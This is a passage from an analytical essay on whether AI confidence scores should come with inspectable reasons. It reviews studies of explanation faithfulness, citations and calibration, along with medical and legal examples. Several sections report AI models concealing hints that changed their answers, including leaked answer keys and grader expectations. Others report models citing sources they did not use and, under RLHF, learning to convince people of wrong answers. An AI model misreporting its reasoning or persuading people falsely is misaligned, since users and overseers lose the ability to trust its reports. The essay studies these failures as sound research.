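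CLUE chooses the phrases for its explanation using the attention head in the model's last layer that mattered most to the verdict. Attention heads are small components that relate words to each other. CLUE sorts words with strong links into groups, joins neighbouring words into phrases, and ranks pairs of phrases by the average strength of their links. GPT-4o labels the pairs, and the top three go into the explanation. One version of CLUE also steers the model towards those phrases as it writes, by cutting the weight of all other words to 1% of its usual value in 100 of the model's attention heads.

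Errors at any of these steps can end up in the text. Sun and colleagues found that some phrases were fragments and some labels were wrong. The windmill explanation seems to have both faults, since "expended to" means nothing by itself and the quotation in the headline wasn't really agreement. The models also often ignored the phrases they were given. At best, their explanations mentioned only 44% of the pairs.

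The researchers call their test of faithfulness, in which they inserted random words into the input, Entropy-CCT. Its score is a correlation:

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(q(1 − q))

Here, M₁ is the average change in entropy for inserted words that the explanation mentions, and M₀ is the average for those it doesn't. The standard deviation of all the changes is s, and q is the share of words mentioned. Suppose explanations mention 20 of 100 inserted words. Those 20 changed the entropy by 0.07 on average, the other 80 changed it by 0.05, and the standard deviation of all 100 changes is 0.08. Then r = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

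CLUE's best scores were about this high. By the researchers' conversion, such a score means that explanations mentioned influential words about 10 percentage points more often than uninfluential ones. With steering, four of the six scores were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. The test is also narrow, because an explanation could correctly identify two conflicting studies as the source of the doubt and still lose marks for leaving out an incidental adjective.

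Readers ranked CLUE's explanations first only slightly more often than expected by chance. Twelve people each ranked three explanations of the same claims, one from ordinary prompting and two from different versions of CLUE. They put a CLUE explanation first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% of the time for overall quality. Random ranking would have done so 67% of the time, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE.

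The method also covers only doubt that comes from conflict within the evidence the model has read. If a chatbot is unsure of a dose because nobody has told it about the child's kidneys, no phrases conflict, and CLUE cannot produce a useful explanation.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects how the model reached its output, whether it makes sense to people, and whether it helps them achieve their goals. Entropy-CCT measures the first, and rankings mostly measure the second. Measuring the third requires an experiment in which people make decisions.

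### A score, an argument or an account of doubt

Warren and colleagues ran such an experiment with 208 people, and it comes closest to testing whether a stated confidence should have a reason behind it. Each person judged eight claims with help from an AI that showed its verdict and its confidence as a percentage. One group also read an uncertainty explanation produced with CLUE, another read a verdict explanation, and the third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. All three groups could click to open the two passages of evidence on the same page.

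In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, but people often read the evidence provided and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore limited participants to five minutes per claim and changed the question. Participants now imagined that their job was to publish fact-checks, and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Score only |
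|---|---|---|---|
| **Used the AI's verdict when it was right** | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| **Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong** | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| **Based their decision partly on the evidence** | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| **Based their decision partly on the explanation** | 59% | 61% | 34% |
| **Opened all the evidence** | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people accepted the AI's verdict. People who read about the AI's doubts accepted the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones. In all three groups, people accepted a right verdict or declined a wrong one between 68% and 70% of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

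People named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. They named the explanation for 51.8% and the AI's confidence for 31%. Only three of the 208 never opened a passage. In the experiment with Theta, people clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could. The difference may be partly because those sources were on other websites, while here the text was one click away on the same page. The task may also have mattered, since imagining they were about to publish a fact-check gave people an obvious reason to read the evidence.

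The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right half the time whether its confidence was high or low, so the percentage couldn't help anyone tell a right verdict from a wrong one. It still swayed people, who used 63% of the high-confidence verdicts but only 47% of the low-confidence ones. Yet even the group with only a score used right verdicts twice as often as wrong ones. Some of them already knew something about the claims, but most of their ability to tell the verdicts apart must have come from reading the passages. This is the best support so far for premise 4, that people inspect evidence and use it well, at least when the evidence is short and very easy to reach.

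The experiment also isn't evidence against well-tested scores, because the score it used was designed to be worthless. A score that reliably separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones would have helped people choose which verdicts to use, and the passages might then have added less.

The two groups with explanations read less of the evidence and decided about equally well. An explanation that quotes the key phrases can save a reader from opening the second passage, and some participants said they used the text as a summary. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Skipping the evidence was fairly safe here because the passages were short and the researchers had checked each explanation, making small edits where it left out something they wanted. A model that quoted selectively from a 50-page report would be much harder to catch.

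People who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). This could mean that trust makes people careless, or that people who read the evidence found the AI's mistakes and stopped trusting it. One participant described a third possibility: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement, at 3.8 and 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.3. Opinions of the uncertainty explanations were mixed, though, and one person called some of them "very contradictory". This isn't surprising if many were like the one about the windmill, in which a single headline both raised and lowered the AI's confidence.

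Many participants also wanted to know where the passages came from. The researchers had removed the sources' names so that people wouldn't simply trust the ones they knew, and had told everyone to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. People tried to guess the sources anyway. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, which is a poor guide because false articles can include them too.

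Choosing to do more research is also an easier test than error recovery. Participants could decline a wrong verdict without having to find the right one, and they lost nothing by declining a right verdict because everyone received the same pay. A newspaper with a deadline would lose time researching a claim that the AI had already judged correctly.

The biggest gap in the design is that every group had evidence. The AI's text gave the score-only group just a score, but the group could read everything the AI had read, and did so 83% of the time. A fourth group with the same percentages and no passages would have shown how much the evidence helped. That group would probably have done much worse, since people had never seen the claims before in 58% of cases and the percentages were no help. A fairer comparison would also give such a group a score that had been right in the past, and measure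 how much the passages still added.

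## Whether the reason shown is the one behind the confidence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 2,047 is prime. The chatbot guesses "no", states 95% confidence, and only then works out that 2,047 is 23 × 89. The reader can multiply the two factors and be certain that the answer is right, even though it began as a guess.

Now suppose the chatbot adds, "I'm 95% sure because I found the factors." That is false, since it stated 95% before it had any factors. The explanation does no harm for 2,047, because the reader already knows whether that number is prime. But if the chatbot later says with 95% confidence that 2,027 isn't prime and shows no factors, a reader who believed the explanation will wrongly assume that it has found some, even though 2,027 is prime.

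A valid argument or a supporting source lets people check an answer. A statement about why a system is confident is a claim about the system, and it is false if the confidence was based on something else. Premise 5, that the evidence shown is what the confidence depends on, is about such claims.

False reasons for doubt are probably the most dangerous. The chatbot might tell the nurse that it is only 85% sure of a dose because it knows nothing about the child's kidneys. She finds out that they are healthy and considers the doubt resolved. If the chatbot in fact gives 85% for nearly every dose, she has stopped looking for an error even though the risk of one is as high as before.

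If a confidence score is computed from similar past cases, it necessarily depends on those cases. But when a language model writes a reason for its confidence, the confidence may not depend on that reason, as Sun and colleagues found when they tested explanations of doubt.

### Reasoning that leaves out what changed the answer

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a cause for the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning includes it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues to their prompts, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning included other grounds for the new answers instead.

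Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results: when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its working only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long working doesn't indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

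Young then ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

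Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
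| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The scoring methods differ most on the hint that gives a professor's view. A model's written reasoning can mention that view and then present the answer as the result of independent analysis. A keyword search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but a stricter judge may not, so the figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, a looser standard and possible updates to the model.

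Readers who see only the final reply are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models' working mentioned it about 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some of this gap exists only because a short reply has to leave things out, but the reply is the part most people read.

Reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificial, planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" when asked each question separately. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models on ordinary questions, but not entirely faithful.

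A model's answer may also be fixed before it writes most of its reasoning, as in the prime-number example. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small programs that predict something from a model's internal activity. The probes predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B when the models had written only part of their reasoning. Another language model read the same partial reasoning and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

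On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the text at about the same pace as in the probes' predictions, though the match was closer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, and stopping early cut the text by only 30%. This is consistent with other work reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

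The model's expressions of doubt in its working generally matched changes inside the model. The model backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift.

The text alone may not show whether the answer or the reasoning came first. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), seven open models either solved maths problems or justified correct answers they had been given. Both kinds of text ended at the same right answer, but the models' internal activity differed detectably between them. A sound justification is as good as a genuine solution for checking the mathematics, but only the solution helps explain how the model reached its answer.

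Faithful reasoning isn't a sign of a correct answer either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how far models' answers depended on steps outside those that should logically support them, and found no consistent link with correctness. This dependence did rise with the model's uncertainty in every model and dataset, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If this holds more widely, written reasoning is least informative about where an answer came from when the nurse most needs to know why the model is unsure.

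### Citations for answers the model already had

A model can also answer from memory and then cite a page that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also influenced what the model wrote. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a page saying so without having used it. The reader would see the same sentence and link if the model had used the page.

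Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. After it had answered a question, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different document without any supporting facts. They then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Some of the citations behind the two higher figures may have been justified, since a relevant document could have supported the statement in other words. The random documents' only connection to the statement was the added phrase.

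Whether a model cites a source can also be determined separately from its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a helpful or an irrelevant document. They swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs to find out which parts controlled citing. Citing depended heavily on whether the name in the question ("Uganda") also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the parts that most affected citing. A 20% boost to the parts that promoted citing made the model supply more than 90% of the citations it had been missing, with almost no effect on whether its answers were right.

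Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this most directly in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one in every document the model had retrieved, then asked the question again. A model that relied on the documents would give the false version, and one that relied on memory would repeat the original. Among answers that gave either version, the share from memory was 1.2% for the smallest of six models, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

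The four models that cited reliably still attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory, although every cited document now contradicted the answer. Software that checks whether a document supports a claim couldn't distinguish these answers from the others. Its average AUROC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

Most answers in this test came from the documents, so the results are more encouraging for citations than those of Wallat and colleagues. The rates depended on the size of the change. In the largest model, 8.5% of answers came from memory when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century. That model also flagged the altered source as seemingly wrong in about a quarter of cases. It had only 14 billion parameters, so today's leading models may behave differently.

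An unfaithful citation is often harmless to a nurse who opens the link and finds the same dose. It may even be slightly better evidence than a faithful one, because the chatbot's memory and the page are then two separate sources (unless the chatbot learned the dose from that page). But it can be dangerous if the page has changed since the chatbot learned the dose. If a drug reference halved its maximum dose last month, the chatbot might give the old dose from memory and link to the new page. A nurse who reads the page will catch the error, but one who only sees the link will think the dose is up to date.

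### The stated figure and the confidence inside

A reason can explain a model's stated confidence only if it identifies what that confidence depends on. The stated confidence may reflect some internal state of the model. If so, evidence that changes the state should also change the stated confidence. Recent studies find only a loose connection between the two.

In small models, stated confidence can be much higher than the confidence implied by token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average gaps of 25 to 60 points on the same questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model trained to forecast events did better but was still overconfident. Forecasts it made with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time. A probe of the model's internal activity had a calibration error of 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated figures, so the model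 contained better information than it gave its users.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why a model's stated confidence can fail to match its accuracy. The researchers treated the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as a point in a space, and used probes to find directions along which a given quantity rises. One direction tracked how often the model was right and another tracked the confidence it stated, and the two were almost at right angles. Shifting the activity along the second direction raised or lowered the stated confidence. A model can therefore state more confidence with little change in its internal signal of accuracy.

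Stated confidence can be as well calibrated as the alternatives. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, an internal signal and agreement between repeated answers all had calibration errors of about 4 points. But agreement did more than twice as well as stated confidence on a measure of how well each separated questions by accuracy.

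Reasoning models also express confidence in words throughout their working. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the wording of each step with three estimates of internal confidence, based on token probabilities, on internal activity and on whether the model would write a similar step again. They scored each step as

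F = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is how certain the wording sounds and C is the internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. A step that sounds 90% certain when the internal confidence is 60% scores 0.7. The models' overall scores were mostly between 0.64 and 0.78.

These scores are hard to interpret, because a model can score well even if its wording doesn't track its internal confidence. If internal confidence always lies between 70% and 90%, wording that always conveys 80% will score at least 0.9. Correlations are more informative. Across whole pieces of working, the correlation between wording and internal confidence was 0.63 when the researchers estimated internal confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they estimated it from repeated steps. These results differ enough that there may be no single internal confidence for the wording to match.

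Training on long reasoning made the match between wording and internal confidence worse. After such training, one Llama model wrote with more hesitation and self-correction. On graduate-level science questions, its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on the certainty scale, while two estimates of its internal confidence rose slightly. Prompts asking for more faithful wording made almost no difference in the reasoning models tested. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities doesn't by itself make its stated confidence follow them.

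Internal confidence does affect what models do, though. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with the option of declining to answer. The less confident a model had been the first time, the more often it declined. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%.

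The researchers tested whether confidence was the cause using Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They recorded how its internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new ones. It declined 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

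They also asked each model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence based on token probabilities, and were worse than it at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet each measure helped predict when a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the other. Stated confidence therefore carries information about what the model will do. But the nurse sees only the stated confidence, and an explanation that is true of one kind of confidence could be false of the other.

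### Training the figure and training the reason

Developers have tried to link reasons to confidence through training. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has a model answer each training question many times. Agreement among the answers sets the confidence score, and a second model compares the lines of reasoning and summarizes where they conflict. If 17 of 20 replies gave the same dose and the other three assumed a stronger syrup, the summary would express uncertainty about the syrup's strength. The developers then train the first model to produce both the score and the summary, and use further training with rewards to improve the score.

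In the training examples, the reason and the score come from the same source, which improves on asking a model to explain itself. But the trained model writes both directly for a new question, so it could learn to write plausible summaries about syrup without its confidence depending on the syrup.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues focus on the stated figure. After each answer, the model receives

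reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The table shows the rewards, along with the average reward for a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
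| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

The model earns the highest average reward by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Training with this reward therefore encourages both accuracy and calibration.

The formula contains no term for the reason. Suppose a model gives the same correct dose in two replies, each with 90% confidence. In one, it truthfully says that its confidence rests on a dosing table. In the other, it cites a clinical trial it made up. Both replies score 0.99. Training might still favour honest reasoning where it helps the model find the right answer or the right confidence figure, but a false explanation written after that figure does not lower the score.

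Developers could instead reward reasons that people find convincing, but models may then learn to persuade people of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

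Those people were judging answers, which they could have checked with more time. Someone who reads "I'm 85% sure because I don't know about the kidneys" can't check from the text whether the missing information affected the figure. Training on approval would reward explanations that sound right, whether or not they are true. Ulmer and colleagues point out that human speakers, too, may choose the message most likely to have the desired effect, regardless of its truth. Training on approval is less risky when the reason is a calculation such as 23 × 89, because readers who do the multiplication will approve of it only if it is correct.

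A better approach is to reward explanations for being true. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test in which researchers change the factors that a model described as decisive in its reasoning, then check whether it behaves as that reasoning implied. The paper proposes using the result as a training signal. To test stated confidence, researchers would ask the model about the same dose but give the child's kidney function as normal. If the kidneys were the reason for the doubt, the stated confidence should rise above 85%.

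The nurse can test this herself by telling the chatbot that the kidneys are healthy. If the figure stays at 85%, the kidneys probably weren't the reason for it. A rise would be weaker evidence, because the chatbot might raise its figure after any reassuring message. She would also have to tell it something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the child's eyes, and see whether the figure changes.

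## Tested scores without reasons, and who should do the inspecting

Suppose a hospital gives the nurse a program that only calculates children's doses, so that she doesn't have to test a chatbot's explanations. Pharmacists have checked 3,000 of the program's answers against the correct doses, all given with 99.9% confidence, and found no mistakes. If the program made one error in 1,000 answers, the chance of finding no mistakes in 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so its true error rate is probably lower. The nurse seems justified in acting on the next answer without seeing a reason for it.

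If she is, we have reason to doubt premise 6, the claim that the benefits of inspectable reasons outweigh their burdens and that no less burdensome safeguard works as well. Here the pharmacists did all the checking in advance, and no nurse has to repeat it.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine often relies on results that nobody can explain. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

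Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back. Clinical trials later showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

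Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand, so it makes sense to ask them for the calculation. Medical theories are much less dependable, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

These cases show that a trial can be better evidence than a theory. They are a weaker argument against inspectable reasons, because people can inspect a trial too. A doctor who doubts that aspirin will help her patient can read the trials and see whether similar patients took part.

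Requiring reasons could still do harm if it led hospitals to use less accurate software. Suppose an opaque program misses 5 of every 100 cancers and a program that gives reasons misses 8. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, the opaque program would miss 500 and the other would miss 800. If doctors catch 20% of the opaque program's misses, 400 patients still go undiagnosed. Doctors would have to catch half of the other program's misses to do equally well. Few explanations help that much. Even ChatGPT-5's explanations of logic questions, which worked unusually well, fell just short of that.

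Developers don't always face this choice, though. They can add a link to a dosing table without making the dose any less accurate.

### Reliable but opaque

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. The paper's example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff can trust a dose because the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow its computations.

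They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- *Verification and validation*: developers compare the results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis*: researchers find out whether a result reflects the thing they are modelling or is only a product of the model's simplifications.
- *Track record*: people have designed and used such systems before, successfully or not.
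- *Expert knowledge*: specialists judge the system and its results.

"Most of the time" is a low standard for chemotherapy, and the definition doesn't set a higher one for dangerous decisions. A hospital would have to choose its own threshold, as the nurse did when she decided to check any dose with a stated confidence below 99.9%.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't solve the problem of opacity. Developers often explain an opaque program by building a second one to show which factors led to the result. But users can't tell whether the second program describes the first correctly, so they now have two opaque programs to trust. The experiments on faithfulness support this worry, but it applies only to explanations of how the AI works. A nurse who finds the dose in a drug reference doesn't have to believe anything about how the chatbot works.

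Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two doctors who both want to keep the baby safe might still disagree. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never need them. Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies the doctors in believing the result, but not in acting on it without further thought. This weakens the case for scores without reasons less than it might seem to, because the doctors are weighing harms and may not need to know why the algorithm rated the risk as it did.

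Two of Durán and Jongsma's concessions matter more. They accept that reliability varies from place to place. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. They also add transparency to their signs of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, and they leave the details for another time. They acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that their commentators worried most about the merits of the view, particularly as an alternative to transparency.

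### Deferring to an expert

A second argument for bare scores starts from how laypeople should treat experts. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that if someone is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by working it out alone, the expert's belief should replace the person's own reasons on the question rather than be added to them as further evidence.

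Suppose a patient and her doctor consider 100 medical questions. They agree on 80 and are right about all of them. On the other 20, the doctor is right 16 times and the patient 4 times. If the patient always defers, she will be right 96 times. If she instead weighs the doctor's reasons against her own and overrides him in half the disagreements, more or less at random, she will lose eight right answers and gain two, so seeing his reasons will have lowered her total to 90.

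Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that people who set aside all their own reasons have no way to recognise an outrageous claim. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else we know. In the example, the doctor might twice prescribe a drug that the patient knows she is allergic to. If she overrides him only those two times, she will be right 98 times.

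A defender of deference can answer that a doctor who overlooks a patient's allergy is, for the moment, no longer the better judge. But Lackey is right that the patient can notice this only if she keeps in mind what she knows. The example also shows that people have to be selective about overriding an adviser, because it helps only when they are more likely than the adviser to be right on that particular question. An allergy is a good reason to override a doctor, but a vague feeling that the doctor is wrong usually isn't.

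Professionals could end up in the patient's position. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI surpasses doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have an obligation to align their verdicts with it, unless something outweighs that obligation. That exception matters because an AI can be better on average and still not know what the doctor has just learned from the patient. Patients can tell from a cardiologist's training which questions she is qualified to answer, but a chatbot will answer nearly anything in the same tone, so a good record on drug doses is no reason to defer to it about a rash.

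### Where a good record misleads

A record covers past cases, and the next one may be different. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example. One model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die was simple enough for people to read, and it contained a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A neural network was more accurate but had learned from the same data. A hospital that used the network's scores to decide whom to send home might have sent home asthma patients who needed intensive care.

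Testing the network on more past patients wouldn't have exposed the danger, because those patients had also received the extra care. A doctor who read "lower risk because of asthma" would have objected at once.

Defenders of tested scores reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, but the hospital needed a different prediction. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and hospitals should likewise use a score only for the decisions on which someone has tested it. This rule is sensible, but following it requires someone to notice when the question has changed, and they can't tell that from the score alone.

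Hospitals can also keep testing a program after they start using it. Suppose staff check 100 random answers a month and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, they will notice in about 74% of months. If it stays at 1%, they will have a false alarm in about 2% of months. But with such checks, staff discover the problem after patients have received wrong doses. Staff also have to find out the right answers, which may take years for a forecast.

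Averages can hide groups for whom a program works badly. If 2% of the pharmacists' 3,000 cases were children with kidney disease, there were only 60 such cases. When a program makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. That is 1 in 1,000 for children in general but 1 in 20 for children with kidney disease, so the nurse has little reason to trust a confidence of 99.9% for them.

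The developer should test more children with kidney disease, but nobody can test every group. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient define 1,024 groups, so 3,000 cases would average about three per group. A note that the program assumed healthy kidneys helps with a group nobody thought to test, if the note is true and the nurse reads it. The AI's accuracy on similar cases can also help, but only if the program groups patients by the facts that matter.

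Developers can also game the test by using mostly easy questions. Suppose a buyer requires that answers marked "99%" be right 99% of the time. A developer tests the program on 1,900 easy questions, all of which it gets right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 80 right. The program meets the requirement with 1,980 of 2,000 answers right, but a user with a hard question has a one in five chance of getting a wrong answer. Buyers can reduce this risk by having an outsider choose the questions and keep them secret.

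Switching from tested scores to reasons doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, since developers can train a model to write persuasive explanations as easily as they can pick easy test questions. The hardest reasons to fake are those anyone can check, such as a calculation or a passage in a trusted reference.

None of these replies helps a person who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because its AI gives a 90% chance that she won't repay. Even if that figure is perfectly calibrated, one in ten people with the same score would have repaid. She can't argue that she is one of them if she doesn't know what counted against her. If the bank tells her that the AI found an unpaid debt, she may be able to show that it belongs to someone with the same name.

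She may be owed a reason simply because the decision affects her life, even if reasons don't make bank staff more accurate. In this case, giving her one also improves accuracy, because she knows more about her own debts than the bank or the AI does. So the bank should show the evidence to her as well as to its staff, who can't know that the debt isn't hers.

### A proof that nobody reads

In mathematics, a person can have an excellent reason to believe a result without reading its proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second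 without sleeping would take more than six months.

The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's core program accepts a line only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before, and rejects the proof if any of its 17 million lines doesn't. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports computer checks that also confirmed the proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

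The proof would be just as good whether Claude stated 60% or 99.9% confidence, and mathematicians don't need to know how Claude came up with it. They do need to confirm that the formal statement at the end expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. They also have to trust the checking program. All this takes very little work compared with reading the proof.

We trust the checker partly because of its record, so the reliabilists have a point even here. But a record is much better evidence for a checker than for an AI that answers questions. A proof checker applies the same few rules to every line, even when the theorem is new. A chatbot asked about a child with a rare disease may have to do something that no test covered.

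### Which everyday claims could have a checker?

Few ordinary claims have a proof, but a program can often check part of what supports them.

| Claim | What a program could check | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| "A child of 15 kg should get 150 mg" | The multiplication and the limits in a dosing table | Whether the weight and the choice of drug are right |
| "These two drugs shouldn't be taken together" | A current list of drug interactions | Whether the patient takes both |
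| "Page 12 of the lease bans pets" | Whether the quoted words are on page 12 | Whether another clause makes an exception |
| "This code sorts any list of names" | Many test lists or, with more work, a formal proof | Whether alphabetical order is what the user wanted |
| "This mole is harmless" | Very little from the photograph alone | Whether to have a laboratory examine the mole |
| "This company will be bankrupt within a year" | Nothing until the year is over | How far to trust the forecast |

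A checked answer can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the child's chart gives a weight of 33 pounds, which is 15 kg, but the program reads it as 33 kg and multiplies by 10 mg per kg to get 330 mg. The arithmetic is correct, but the dose is more than twice what it should be. Mathematicians face the same risk when they translate a conjecture into Lean, so they inspect the final statement carefully.

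Partial checks are still useful. If a dose depends on five claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is a 77% chance that all of them are true. If software confirms three, the chance rises to 90%, and the nurse has only two left to check. She might be willing to check two claims about a child she knows, though she wouldn't have checked five.

No program can inspect the reasons for the claims at the bottom of the table, which are forecasts and diagnoses from images. Written reasons for these claims are also the hardest for people to verify. A well-tested score may therefore be the best available guide to them, as it is for the weather. A reason is most useful to a human reader when some of the evidence concerns something she knows or can easily find out, and the software can't.

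### When US law lets software avoid testing

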